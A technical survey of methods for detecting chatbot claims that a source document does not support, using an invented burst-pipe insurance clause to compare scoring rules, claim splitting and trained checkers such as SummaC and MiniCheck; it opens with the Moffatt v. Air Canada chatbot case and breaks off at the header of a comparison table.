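# Detecting claims in chatbot answers that a source document does not support

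## What it means for a document to support an answer

Many chatbots answer from a supplied document, such as a help page, a contract or an insurance policy. An answer can read well and still contain statements that the document does not support. Automatic checkers look for such statements by comparing the answer with the document. Researchers have built these checkers using word matching, specially trained models and general language models.

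In a small-claims case from British Columbia, a chatbot's answer contradicted the page it linked to. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's support chatbot replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced bereavement rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out requests made after travel was complete. Moffatt bought two tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

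The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. It also held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks* expect other courts to follow this approach.

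The decision does not establish what kind of program wrote the reply. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. A spokesperson quoted in National's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* said that the chatbot predated generative AI. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the case, raises the possibility of a rule-based program that matched keywords to scripted replies, in which case the script may have been out of date. The case is therefore weak evidence about language models, but it does show that any checker's result depends on the document it is given. A checker comparing the reply with the bereavement page could have found a plain contradiction, while one given only an outdated script that agreed with the reply would have accepted it.

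Unlike scripted chatbots, those built on language models compose each answer a word or part of a word at a time. The model draws on its prompt, which is the text it reads before it writes, and on outside knowledge learned in training. If the document is short, the operator's software puts all of it into the prompt. If there is too much text, the software cuts it into passages beforehand and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts the user's question in the same way and puts only the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. In both cases, nothing in the procedure ties a sentence of the answer to a specific passage. The model can misread a passage, merge two, or fill a gap with what similar documents usually say.

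### Supported, contradicted, not found

The source document is the text a chatbot had to answer from, and it is the only evidence a checker may use. A claim is one statement in the answer that can be true or false on its own. A claim is supported if the document establishes it, contradicted if the document rules it out, and not found if the document does neither. Claims that are contradicted or not found are both called unsupported.

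These verdicts come from older work on checking written statements. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) produced 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and annotators labelled each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) applied the same three-way choice to 607 non-disclosure agreements, using 17 statements of the kind a lawyer would look for, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." Annotators recorded whether each contract entails the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, and marked the passages that justify the first two labels. Entailment is the technical word for support, and means that the claim must be true if the document is true. Sorting pairs of texts into entailed, contradicted and neutral is a standard task called natural language inference (NLI).

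Research on summaries uses different terms for the same distinction. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a statement that contradicts the source an intrinsic hallucination and one that can't be verified from the source an extrinsic hallucination. For example, a summary contains an intrinsic hallucination if it dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. If an article on COVID-19 vaccines does not mention China, a summary that adds that China has started clinical trials contains an extrinsic hallucination.

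"Must be true" is a demanding standard for human annotators to apply. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) offers a test in ordinary words. A passage P supports a statement s if a typical reader would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree that "According to P, s". The test allows for inference. If a passage says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968, it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't state his age. Other inferences are less certain. A passage that lists three films with running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy is 558 minutes long only for a reader who knows that those three films make up the trilogy. A checker therefore needs some outside knowledge to understand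 the document, but must not use that knowledge as evidence.

Rashkin and colleagues set a strict test for completeness. They asked annotators whether the source supported all of the information in the output, and told them to answer no if the output was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even slight details. For contracts and policies, this is probably the most important instruction in their guidelines, because so much of the meaning depends on details.

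Many checkers return only two verdicts. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small trained checkers, merges "contradicted" and "not found" into "unsupported" because contradictions are rare in its test data. This simplifies training and scoring, but it removes a distinction an operator could use. An operator can often correct a contradicted claim from the document, but has to remove a claim that is not found or look for it in another document.

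### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is faithful if it agrees with its source document and factual if it agrees with the world. A claim can be either one without the other.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give an example from BBC news in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. An article described Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. One model's summary called it the 2016 election. The year was right but wasn't in the article, so that detail was factual but unfaithful. An answer can also be faithful but not factual, when it accurately repeats something wrong or out of date in the document.

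Researchers disagree about whether an answer is at fault when it adds true information that the source lacks. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions in summaries, where background knowledge can help the reader, though over 90% of the extrinsic additions in their study turned out to be false. That rate comes from models built in 2020 or earlier and may not hold for current ones. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of checkers on 11 datasets, accepts only what the source text contains, because people differ over what is true of the world and checking against one given text is a better-defined task.

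In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) show that whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on what is taken as the truth. In their example, a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. If it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues conclude that every evaluation should specify what it takes as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Their definition covers only claims that are false by the chosen standard, not those whose status is unknown, so a claim that is not found in the source would not automatically count as a hallucination.

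For an insurance policy or a contract, the strict standard, under which general knowledge doesn't count as support, seems clearly right. General knowledge about insurance describes what most insurers do, but the customer needs to know what their own insurer has promised. A chatbot that fills a gap with the usual industry practice may be correct most of the time, but the customer can't tell when it is wrong.

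### A burst-pipe clause and five answers

The following clause is invented, and so are the answers to it:

> We cover damage from a burst pipe if you report it within 14 days, except where the home has been empty for more than 30 days in a row.

Suppose a customer asks whether the policy covers a burst pipe. Reporting within 14 days is a condition, which must be met before the right to payment applies. The part about the empty home is an exclusion, an exception to the rule. Both are qualifications, which are any wording that limits a statement.

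| Name | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes, if you report the damage within 14 days and the home has not been empty for more than 30 days in a row. | Supported |
| 30-day answer | Yes, if you report the damage within 30 days and the home has not been empty for more than 30 days in a row. | Contradicted |
| No-exclusion answer | Yes, if you report the damage within 14 days. | Unsupported |
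| Plumber answer | Yes, if you report the damage within 14 days, use a plumber we have approved, and the home has not been empty for more than 30 days in a row. | Not found |
| Hotel answer | Yes, if you report the damage within 14 days and the home has not been empty for more than 30 days in a row. We also pay for a hotel during repairs. | Not found |

The 30-day answer gets only one number wrong, and that number does appear in the clause, where it applies to the empty home. A customer who trusted the answer and reported on day 20 could lose the whole claim. The plumber answer adds a condition that makes the policy look stricter than the clause does, so a customer who has already paid a local plumber may never file a claim that the insurer would have met. The hotel answer comes closest to Moffatt's situation, because it invites the customer to spend money and expect to get it back. It might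 be true if another page of the policy grants the allowance, but while the checker has only this clause, the verdict is still "not found".

Everything in the no-exclusion answer comes from the clause, but the answer is wrong because it drops a condition (here, conditions include exclusions). A customer back from six weeks abroad would be covered according to the answer but not under the clause. The answer fails the guidelines of Rashkin and colleagues because it is missing important context, though dropped conditions are hard to classify and the table lists the answer only as "unsupported".

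The other verdicts depend on reading "if" as a requirement, as most customers would. A literal-minded reader could object that the clause guarantees cover to people who report within 14 days but has no rule for day 20, which would change the verdict on the 30-day answer to "not found". That reading would also make the plumber answer "contradicted", because anyone who reports in time is covered, whoever mends the pipe. Both answers are unsupported on either reading, which is a fair argument for scoring checkers on just two verdicts, supported and unsupported, even if the operator loses some detail.

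### How researchers score a checker

Researchers test a checker by running it on claims that people have already labelled and counting how often its verdicts match the labels. Here are invented results for 100 claims, of which 90 are supported.

| | Checker accepts | Checker flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Unsupported claims | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The share of supported claims accepted is 81 out of 90, or 90%. The nine that the checker wrongly flagged are false alarms. The share of unsupported claims caught is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two shares, here 70%. In the notation of *MiniCheck*, where a "positive" is a supported claim,

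balanced accuracy = ½ × ( TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) ),

with TP = 81 (supported and accepted), FN = 9 (supported but flagged), TN = 5 (unsupported and flagged) and FP = 5 (unsupported but accepted).

Plain accuracy would be higher but less informative, at 86%, because the checker was right about 86 claims in 100. A checker that accepted every claim would reach 90% plain accuracy on the same data, but only 50% balanced accuracy. The mix of claims also varies widely between datasets. In the summarisation data that *TRUE* brings together, the proportion of consistent summaries runs from 10.2% in one dataset to 81.6% in another. A checker that flagged every summary would score 89.8% plain accuracy on the first and 18.4% on the second, but 50% balanced accuracy on both.

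For this reason, balanced accuracy is usually the main figure reported. The benchmark LLM-AggreFact, which pools labelled claims from summarisation, question answering and Wikipedia, uses it to rank checkers. *Verify with Caution* (2025) describes the ranking as an average over the datasets. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) still report their result this way in *GauntletScore*, with a score of 79.51.

The average doesn't show which kind of mistake a checker makes. A checker that accepted 50% of supported claims and caught 90% of unsupported ones would also score 70%, but on the 100 claims above it would raise 45 false alarms instead of 9. Even for the checker in the table, 9 of the 14 flags are false alarms. Most claims in most real answers are supported, so even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

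Most checkers give each claim a score, often between 0 and 1, and accept the claim if the score is above a threshold. *MiniCheck* fixes the threshold at the midpoint, normally 0.5. Much of the earlier work tuned a separate threshold for each dataset, which requires labelled examples that the operator of a new chatbot may not have.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of supported claims accepted against the share of unsupported claims accepted, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

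Suppose a checker scores each of the five burst-pipe answers as a whole and gives the no-exclusion answer 0.95, the correct answer 0.90, the 30-day answer 0.45, the plumber answer 0.30 and the hotel answer 0.20. The correct answer outranks three of the four unsupported ones, so AUROC is 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, the checker accepts the correct answer and flags three of the four unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. At 0.25, it flags only the hotel answer, and balanced accuracy falls to 62.5%. AUROC is still 0.75 because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Any threshold that flags the no-exclusion answer also flags the correct one, which has a lower score.

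## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

A single verdict on a whole answer doesn't show which part is wrong, and even one sentence can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) studied short biographies written by chatbots and found an average of 4.4 separate facts per ChatGPT sentence. About 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Many checkers therefore split an answer into claims and judge each one separately.

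### From sentences to claims

A language model usually splits the answer, following written instructions and a few worked examples. It first sets aside text that makes no checkable claim, such as a greeting or an expression of sympathy. The FActScore splitter has no such step. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, object that FActScore treats every claim as one that evidence could prove or disprove, which works for biographies but not for most other writing. Their own splitter extracts only verifiable claims.

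The model then splits the remaining sentences into claims and restores any context each claim has lost. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's 1905 theory and his 1921 Nobel Prize. Splitting it at "and" leaves the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." Checking this claim requires knowing who "he" is, so the model replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name.

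Some sentences are ambiguous even in context. Claimify, a splitter introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), looks for these sentences and assesses whether a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation. If they would, it rewrites the sentence to make that interpretation explicit, and puts any inferred words in brackets because they are less reliable than the original text. If they wouldn't, it discards the sentence. This avoids checking a claim the chatbot never made, but the customer still sees the unchecked sentence, which seems bad if it is an ambiguous promise in an insurance answer.

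Finally, a trained checker or an LLM judge compares each claim with the source document, and the program combines the verdicts. Later sections cover both kinds of checker. Finding things the answer should have mentioned but didn't takes a separate check.

### Averaging, or failing on one claim

The usual score for an answer is a fraction:

score = supported claims / all claims.

Min and colleagues defined a model's FActScore as the average of this fraction over its answers, excluding questions it declines. RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for testing chatbots that answer from retrieved text, uses the same fraction as its faithfulness metric, with the retrieved text as the evidence.

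If an answer contains twelve claims and one is false, it scores 11/12, or 0.92. Every claim has equal weight, so the score is the same whether the false claim is about a reporting deadline or the colour of a claim form. Min and colleagues state this equal weighting as an assumption. Padding the answer with twelve more supported claims would raise its score to 0.96 without correcting the error.

The average does suit its intended purpose of comparing models. In one of the paper's examples, two-thirds of the facts in one biography are supported, compared with a tenth in another. A rule that requires every fact to be supported gives both a zero. But a customer with one question about one policy isn't choosing between two flawed answers.

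The alternative is to fail the whole answer if any claim in it is unsupported. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) writes this rule as a logical "and":

V = v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ … ∧ vₚ,

where each v is the verdict on one claim and V is the verdict on the whole. *CLATTER* (2025) gives an LLM judge the same rule in words, and one contradicted or neutral component is enough to make the text unsupported.

This is the right standard for a contract, but it multiplies false alarms. The invented checker from the previous section accepts 90% of supported claims and catches 50% of unsupported ones. If its mistakes on different claims are independent, it accepts an answer made of twelve supported claims only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If one of the twelve is unsupported, it flags the answer 84% of the time, but often because of a false alarm on one of the other eleven. Balanced accuracy falls from 70% on single claims to 56%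 on whole answers. Real mistakes probably cluster, which would reduce the effect, but a checker that seems adequate on single claims can still be close to useless under this rule.

As a compromise, Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, combine the claim scores with a harmonic mean, which is the number of claims divided by the sum of 1/score. A low score reduces this mean much more than it reduces an ordinary average. They chose it because the minimum score, the numerical version of fail-on-one, is too sensitive to a single mistake by the checker. But a long enough answer can still pass when the checker clearly rejects one of its claims. If eleven claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the harmonic mean is 0.56, so the answer passes at their threshold of 0.5, while the minimum would fail it.

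The score also depends on the size of the claims. The 30-day answer from the burst-pipe example scores 0 if it is treated as one claim. It can also be split into three: the policy covers burst pipes on certain conditions, the customer has 30 days to report, and the home must not have been empty for more than 30 days in a row. Only the deadline is wrong, so the score rises to 0.67.

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of splitter matters in medical question answering. A language model expanded 300 doctors' replies from Reddit into chatbot answers, which were then checked against the original replies. The faithfulness score was 81% with the FActScore splitter, 93% with MedScore's own and 94% with VeriScore's. The answers and the judging model stayed the same, but FActScore produced an average of 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore 13.6 and VeriScore 3.9.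 *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, concludes that claim-level results from different splitting policies are not directly interchangeable. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which splitter was used.

### What splitting does to a condition

A sentence that joins two complete statements with "and" is safe to split, because it is true exactly when both statements are true. Conditional sentences are different. Here is another correct answer about the burst-pipe clause:

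> The policy covers burst-pipe damage that you report within 14 days, unless the home has been empty for more than 30 days in a row.

A splitter might turn this answer into "The policy covers burst-pipe damage" and "The policy excludes homes that have been empty for more than 30 days in a row." The clause supports the second claim but not the first, which is false on its own because the policy doesn't pay for every burst pipe. A checker that reads each claim literally would give this correct answer an average score of 0.5 and fail it under the fail-on-one rule.

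A more generous checker would accept the claim about cover, on the grounds that the clause does offer cover for burst pipes. That rescues the correct answer but lets through wrong ones, such as this:

> The policy covers burst-pipe damage if you report it within 14 days or the home has not been empty for more than 30 days in a row.

The "or" should be "and". According to this answer, a customer who waits two months to report the damage is covered as long as the home was occupied. Suppose the splitter produces three fragments: the policy covers burst-pipe damage, reporting has a 14-day limit, and leaving the home empty has a 30-day limit. Each fragment matches the clause, so the answer scores 1.0. The error is in how the answer combines the two conditions, which none of the fragments includes.

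Huang and colleagues saw this kind of leniency when they checked medical claims against a large collection of medical texts. The judging model tended to accept claims that were too general, typically ones that had lost a condition or a reference to their context.

A faithful split of the correct answer does exist. With its conditions read as requirements, the answer is equivalent to these three claims together:

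- The policy covers burst-pipe damage if the customer reports it within 14 days and the home has not been empty for more than 30 days in a row.
- The policy does not cover damage that the customer reports later than that.
- The policy does not cover damage in a home that has been empty for more than 30 days in a row.

Each of these can be checked alone, but the claim that cover applies has to keep both conditions, so it is as long as the original sentence. Telling the splitter to make claims as small as possible makes it more likely to drop a condition. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. In practice, preserving it depends on the splitter's instructions and examples.

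### How often splitters lose a qualification

In Huang and colleagues' study, two annotators marked the claims from three of the medical answers that had changed meaning because they lost a condition or modifier. They marked 17 of the 75 claims from the FActScore splitter, or 23%. In one example of this splitter's output, the original sentence said that doctors might recommend a specialist if the tests were rare or uncommon. The splitter returned "The tests are rare" as a fact, and a separate claim that "they" may recommend a specialist, without the condition.

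MedScore, whose instructions and examples tell the model to keep conditions, lost them in 4 of 39 claims. VeriScore lost none, but it produced only 10 claims from the three answers and found nothing to check in 44 of all 300 answers. Three answers are far too few for a reliable rate, but the difference between 17 in 75 and 4 in 39 suggests that instructions help.

Metropolitansky and Larson ran a much larger test, on 396 answers that Microsoft Copilot had written from web searches. They compared Claimify with VeriScore and two other splitters, SAFE and DnD, which also try to restore missing context. An LLM judged whether each claim followed from the original sentence and its context, and how many of the answer's checkable details the claims covered. To test for missing context, the researchers wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible. They then searched the web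 for evidence on each version separately and recorded how often the two verdicts differed.

| Splitter | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered | Verdict changes with full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |

The last column uses Google searches; with Bing, the figures range from 12.5% to 13.5%. Even with the best splitter, about one in nine claims gets a different verdict once its context is restored. The missing context could be a name, a place or a date as well as a condition, so this rate doesn't measure lost conditions alone. Some verdicts also change because the search can return different pages for a longer claim. A checker with one fixed document wouldn't have that problem, so its rate might be lower.

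VeriScore's claims are accurate, but they leave out 44% of the checkable details, which in a contract could include conditions. The high figures in the column on claims that follow from the answer suggest that few claims drop a condition stated in the answer, since "The policy covers burst-pipe damage" does not follow from a sentence that says the policy covers it only sometimes. But those figures come from general web answers, which may contain far fewer conditions than an insurance policy does.

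Later methods are designed to keep qualifications while still splitting answers into small claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores each core fact with its qualifications attached. For the burst-pipe clause, the core fact would be that the policy covers burst-pipe damage, and the deadline and the exclusion would be attached to it. The judging model checks all three parts together and marks any that are wrong, so the 30-day answer would get two-thirds of the credit, with the deadline marked as wrong. In biographies, 44% of the facts that TriQua extracted needed at least one qualification, compared with 39% in longer answers on subjects such as business and virology.

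On those longer answers, one LLM judge rated 98.5% of TriQua's claims as following from the original text, compared with 97.0% for VeriScore and 92.9% for RefChecker, which breaks text into bare subject-relation-object triples. TriQua is less suited to contracts because an attachment can modify only the core fact, not another attachment. This leaves no obvious place for an exception to an exclusion, such as "unless you had turned off the water".

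*The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the fragments unchanged to find relevant passages, then scores those passages against the full claim, including any conditions. This seems safer for conditional sentences, because a bad split can still harm the search for evidence but doesn't necessarily determine the verdict.

### Whether splitting makes a better checker

Splitting an answer into claims often doesn't improve the final verdicts. In *MiniCheck*, splitting claims further before checking them barely changed GPT-4's performance and had mixed results for the trained checkers, while costs rose by a factor of two to four. Splitting can also be slow. *VeriFastScore*, by Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, reports that methods such as FActScore and VeriScore can take upwards of 100 seconds to check one long answer claim by claim.

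Hu and colleagues found that the effect depends on the checker and on the length of the text. On single claims from Wikipedia, splitting cut MiniCheck's balanced accuracy from 80.0% to between 71.1% and 76.8%, depending on the splitter. AlignScore, a weaker checker, started at 54.8% and gained about two points with the FActScore splitter. They explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity k. Splitting reduces the complexity from k₀ to k₁ but introduces errors of its own, at a combined rate E, from bad splits and repeated searches for evidence. The unsplit text has only its own search error, e. Splitting helps when

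A(k₁) × (1 − E) > A(k₀) × (1 − e).

As an invented example, if E is 10% and e is zero, a weak checker that improves from 60% to 75% on simpler text ends up at 67.5%, a net gain of 7.5 points. A strong checker that improves from 90% to 94% ends up at 84.6%, 5.4 points below where it started.

Their experiment with texts of one to nine sentences fits this account. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a checker's positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true positives it finds). For one-sentence texts, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. A splitter that cuts every sentence into four or five facts therefore produces far more claims than the number that gave the best F1.

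Newer models haven't removed the problem. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested short claims that came with their evidence, using a large Qwen model from 2026 to both split and judge them. Checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2%, while splitting it first gave 85.9% with TriQua, 83.6% with VeriScore and 81.1% with RefChecker. With a smaller Qwen model, TriQua scored four points lower than checking claims whole. The main cause was fail-on-one scoring, which marks a supported claim as unsupported if even one of its pieces is wrongly rejected.

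*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim into smaller ones significantly improved results only when each smaller claim came with its own closely matched evidence. When every smaller claim got the same evidence as the original claim, splitting did not help and often made results worse. A checker that compares each claim with an entire policy also uses the same evidence for every claim, so it may have the same problem.

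*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks an answer in two passes. It splits the answer into claims sentence by sentence, with instructions to keep negations, quantities, times and words such as "may". It then compares each claim with overlapping 25-sentence stretches of the document. If any stretch contradicts the claim, the provisional verdict is "contradicted"; otherwise, one supporting stretch is enough for "supported". In the second pass, the judging model rereads the claim against the whole document and can overturn that verdict. This matters when an insurance policy describes the cover on page 2 and an exclusion on page 9, because page 2 alone would support claims that the exclusion makes false. The whole answer fails if any claim is still unsupported after the second pass.

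Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART on 408 answers and summaries from RAGTruth++, a set in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages. It reached an F1 of 0.776 for detecting flawed answers, while the best competing checker reached 0.424. Without the second pass, RT4CHART scored 0.740. On a larger set of 2,675, which Yu and colleagues had partly relabelled, it scored 0.845 with or without the second pass.

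Splitting contributes less than the gap between 0.776 and 0.424 suggests. When Yu and colleagues gave the same language model the whole answer and document in a single prompt, it scored 0.727. Splitting helped much more with locating the error. F1 for marking the unsupported words was 0.404 with the full procedure and 0.081 with the single prompt. An operator who only needs to block bad answers might reasonably skip the splitting, but there is a much stronger reason to keep it if the answers will be corrected.

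The fail-on-one rule also makes RT4CHART sensitive to the choice of judging model. With GPT-4o mini, it caught 92% of the flawed answers in the larger set, and 78% of its flags were correct. With a more expensive model, GLM-4.7, it caught 99%, but only 66% of its flags were correct.

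## Trained checkers: from word overlap to entailment models

A checker compares the source document with either the whole answer or each claim taken from it. The oldest automatic scores counted the words that appeared in both texts. Researchers then trained small models to make the comparison, and these still need far less computing power than a general language model.

### Why counting shared words fails

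ROUGE, long the standard score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one. The same count could compare an answer with its source document. The correct burst-pipe answer has 24 words, and 21 of them occur in the clause. The 30-day answer also gets 21 out of 24, because its wrong number, 30, occurs in the clause too. Counting pairs of neighbouring words barely helps, since the clause contains 15 of the correct answer's 23 pairs and 14 of the 30-day answer's. The no-exclusion answer scores higher than both on single words, with 8 out of 9.

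In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) attribute the problem to word-overlap metrics weighting all words equally. In their example, adding "not" to a sentence about writing a paper in Vancouver reverses its meaning, but the two versions still share every other word, and "not" counts no more than any of them.

High word overlap with the source can even suggest that an answer is wrong. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested lightweight checkers on HaluEval, a dataset for which ChatGPT wrote plausible but wrong answers. In question answering, the wrong answers tended to share more wording with the source than the right ones. Treating high overlap as evidence of an invented answer gave ROUGE an AUROC of 0.817, so flagging answers with low overlap would have been much less accurate than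 guessing. On summaries, ROUGE scored 0.563, close to chance.

### Asking the same questions of the answer and the document

QAGS, which Wang and colleagues proposed for news summaries, compares facts instead of words. It picks out names and noun phrases from the summary, and a language model writes questions that have those phrases as answers. A second model answers the 20 most probable questions twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The QAGS score is the average word overlap between the two answers to each question.

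In one example, a summary of a rugby league report said Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season. When asked who scored that try, the model answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article. The mismatch shows where the error is. In the 30-day example, a question about the reporting deadline should produce "30 days" from the chatbot's answer and "14 days" from the clause.

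On 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of consistency, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap score. On 239 summaries from XSum, a news dataset with much heavier rewording, QAGS had a correlation of only 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the best word-overlap score.

The choice of questions is a bigger worry for an insurance policy. QAGS takes its questions from the answer, so the no-exclusion answer would never produce a question about empty homes. QuestEval, a later method, also takes questions from the document. QAGS would probably also miss a change from "may" to "shall", since neither word is a name or a noun phrase.

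*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, rates these methods as easier to interpret than entailment models but expensive to run. QAFactEval, an improved version of the approach, needs several models with 1.4 billion parameters between them. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

### FactCC and artificial errors

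Training a checker takes many labelled errors, and human annotation is slow. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) instead generated errors with a program that changed sentences from news articles by rule. Some rules kept the meaning, such as translating a sentence into another language and back. Others changed the meaning by negating the sentence or swapping a name, number or pronoun. The replacement names and numbers came from the same article. The number rule could produce the same error as in the 30-day answer if applied to the burst-pipe clause.

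FactCC, the checker trained on the resulting million labelled examples, is a version of BERT, an early language model that reads text but doesn't write it. It learned to classify each sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the article, and one variant also marked the supporting passage. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that FactCC's weighted accuracy on real summaries was 72.88%, about 20 points higher than that of a BERT model trained on ordinary entailment data. It also reports that FactCC misclassifies summaries that depart far from the article's wording, probably because its training sentences were near copies of article sentences.

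None of the corrupting rules deletes a condition or an exclusion, so FactCC would not learn from its training data that "we cover burst pipes" misstates a clause that covers only some burst pipes.

### SummaC and the maximum rule

Off-the-shelf entailment models had done little better than guessing when used to check summaries. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributed this to the length of the input. Entailment datasets mostly pair one sentence with another, while a news article can run to 50 sentences or more. In the paper's example, a model given a whole document and a three-sentence summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, even though the document did not support one of the three sentences. When the same model compared the texts sentence by sentence, the unsupported sentence never scored above 0.04.

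SummaC therefore builds a matrix. Entry Xᵢⱼ is the probability that document sentence i entails answer sentence j. For each answer sentence, SummaC takes the highest score that any document sentence gives it, then averages these over the N answer sentences:

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Xᵢⱼ

In the example, the highest scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Without its unsupported sentence it would score 0.985.

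Suppose an insurer states its burst-pipe terms in three sentences and a chatbot answers, "We cover damage from a burst pipe. You must report it within 14 days." The scores below are invented.

| Policy sentence | "We cover damage from a burst pipe." | "You must report it within 14 days." |
|---|---|---|
| We cover damage from a burst pipe. | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| You must report the damage within 14 days. | 0.03 | 0.98 |
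| We do not cover a home that has been empty for more than 30 days in a row. | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Highest score | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The answer scores 0.975 even though it leaves out the exclusion in the third policy sentence. That sentence has no effect on the score. Because the rule takes the maximum over the policy's sentences, adding a sentence can raise an answer's score but never lower it, whereas an exclusion is meant to take away something that another sentence grants.

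How much this matters depends on how the policy is drafted. The original burst-pipe clause puts the rule and the exclusion in one sentence, so the entailment model processes them together and may detect the omission. But many policies list their exclusions on a separate page, so the model may check an answer against the rule alone.

A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a trained step that sorts all the scores in a column into 50 bands and learns a weight for each band. This makes it less sensitive to a single unusually high score. It doesn't solve the problem with exclusions, because an exclusion gets an entailment score near zero, as does an irrelevant sentence about the insurer's opening hours. SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six sets of labelled summaries, 5 points above earlier methods.

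AlignScore, from 2023, compares claims with chunks of the document instead of single sentences. Its model was trained on 4.7 million examples from several tasks, including entailment, question answering and summarisation. A chunk can contain both a rule and the exclusion that follows it, which should help with the example above. But an exclusion seven pages later will normally be in a different chunk.

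### MiniCheck, HalluGuard and synthetic documents

*MiniCheck* returns to artificial training data, this time written by a language model. It is meant to teach a small checker to verify every fact in a claim and to combine evidence from several sentences. Two procedures generate the data, one starting from a claim and the other from a document.

The first procedure splits a human-written claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when read together. If the fact is that customers must report a burst pipe within 14 days, the pair might be "Customers must report a burst pipe within the notice period" and "The notice period is 14 days." GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the pairs and so supports the claim. To create an unsupportive document, GPT-4 writes another version without one of these sentences, such as the one that gives the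 length of the notice period. A further check confirms that the fact no longer follows from the new version.

The second procedure starts from real documents, so that the checker also trains on natural text. It cuts each document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. The procedure then deletes the sentences of a part one at a time, and GPT-4 labels which facts in the summary sentence are still supported by the remaining text. The procedure also tests each summary sentence against the other two parts, which may support it indirectly or not at all.

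Both procedures produce claims that one document supports and a nearly identical document doesn't, which discourages a model from judging by topic or wording alone. They yielded only 14,000 examples in total. The best version of MiniCheck was trained on these and 21,000 difficult examples from an existing entailment dataset. The comparison below, from *MiniCheck*, covers about 13,000 claims in the mixed-source benchmark LLM-AggreFact.

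| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Cost of the test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
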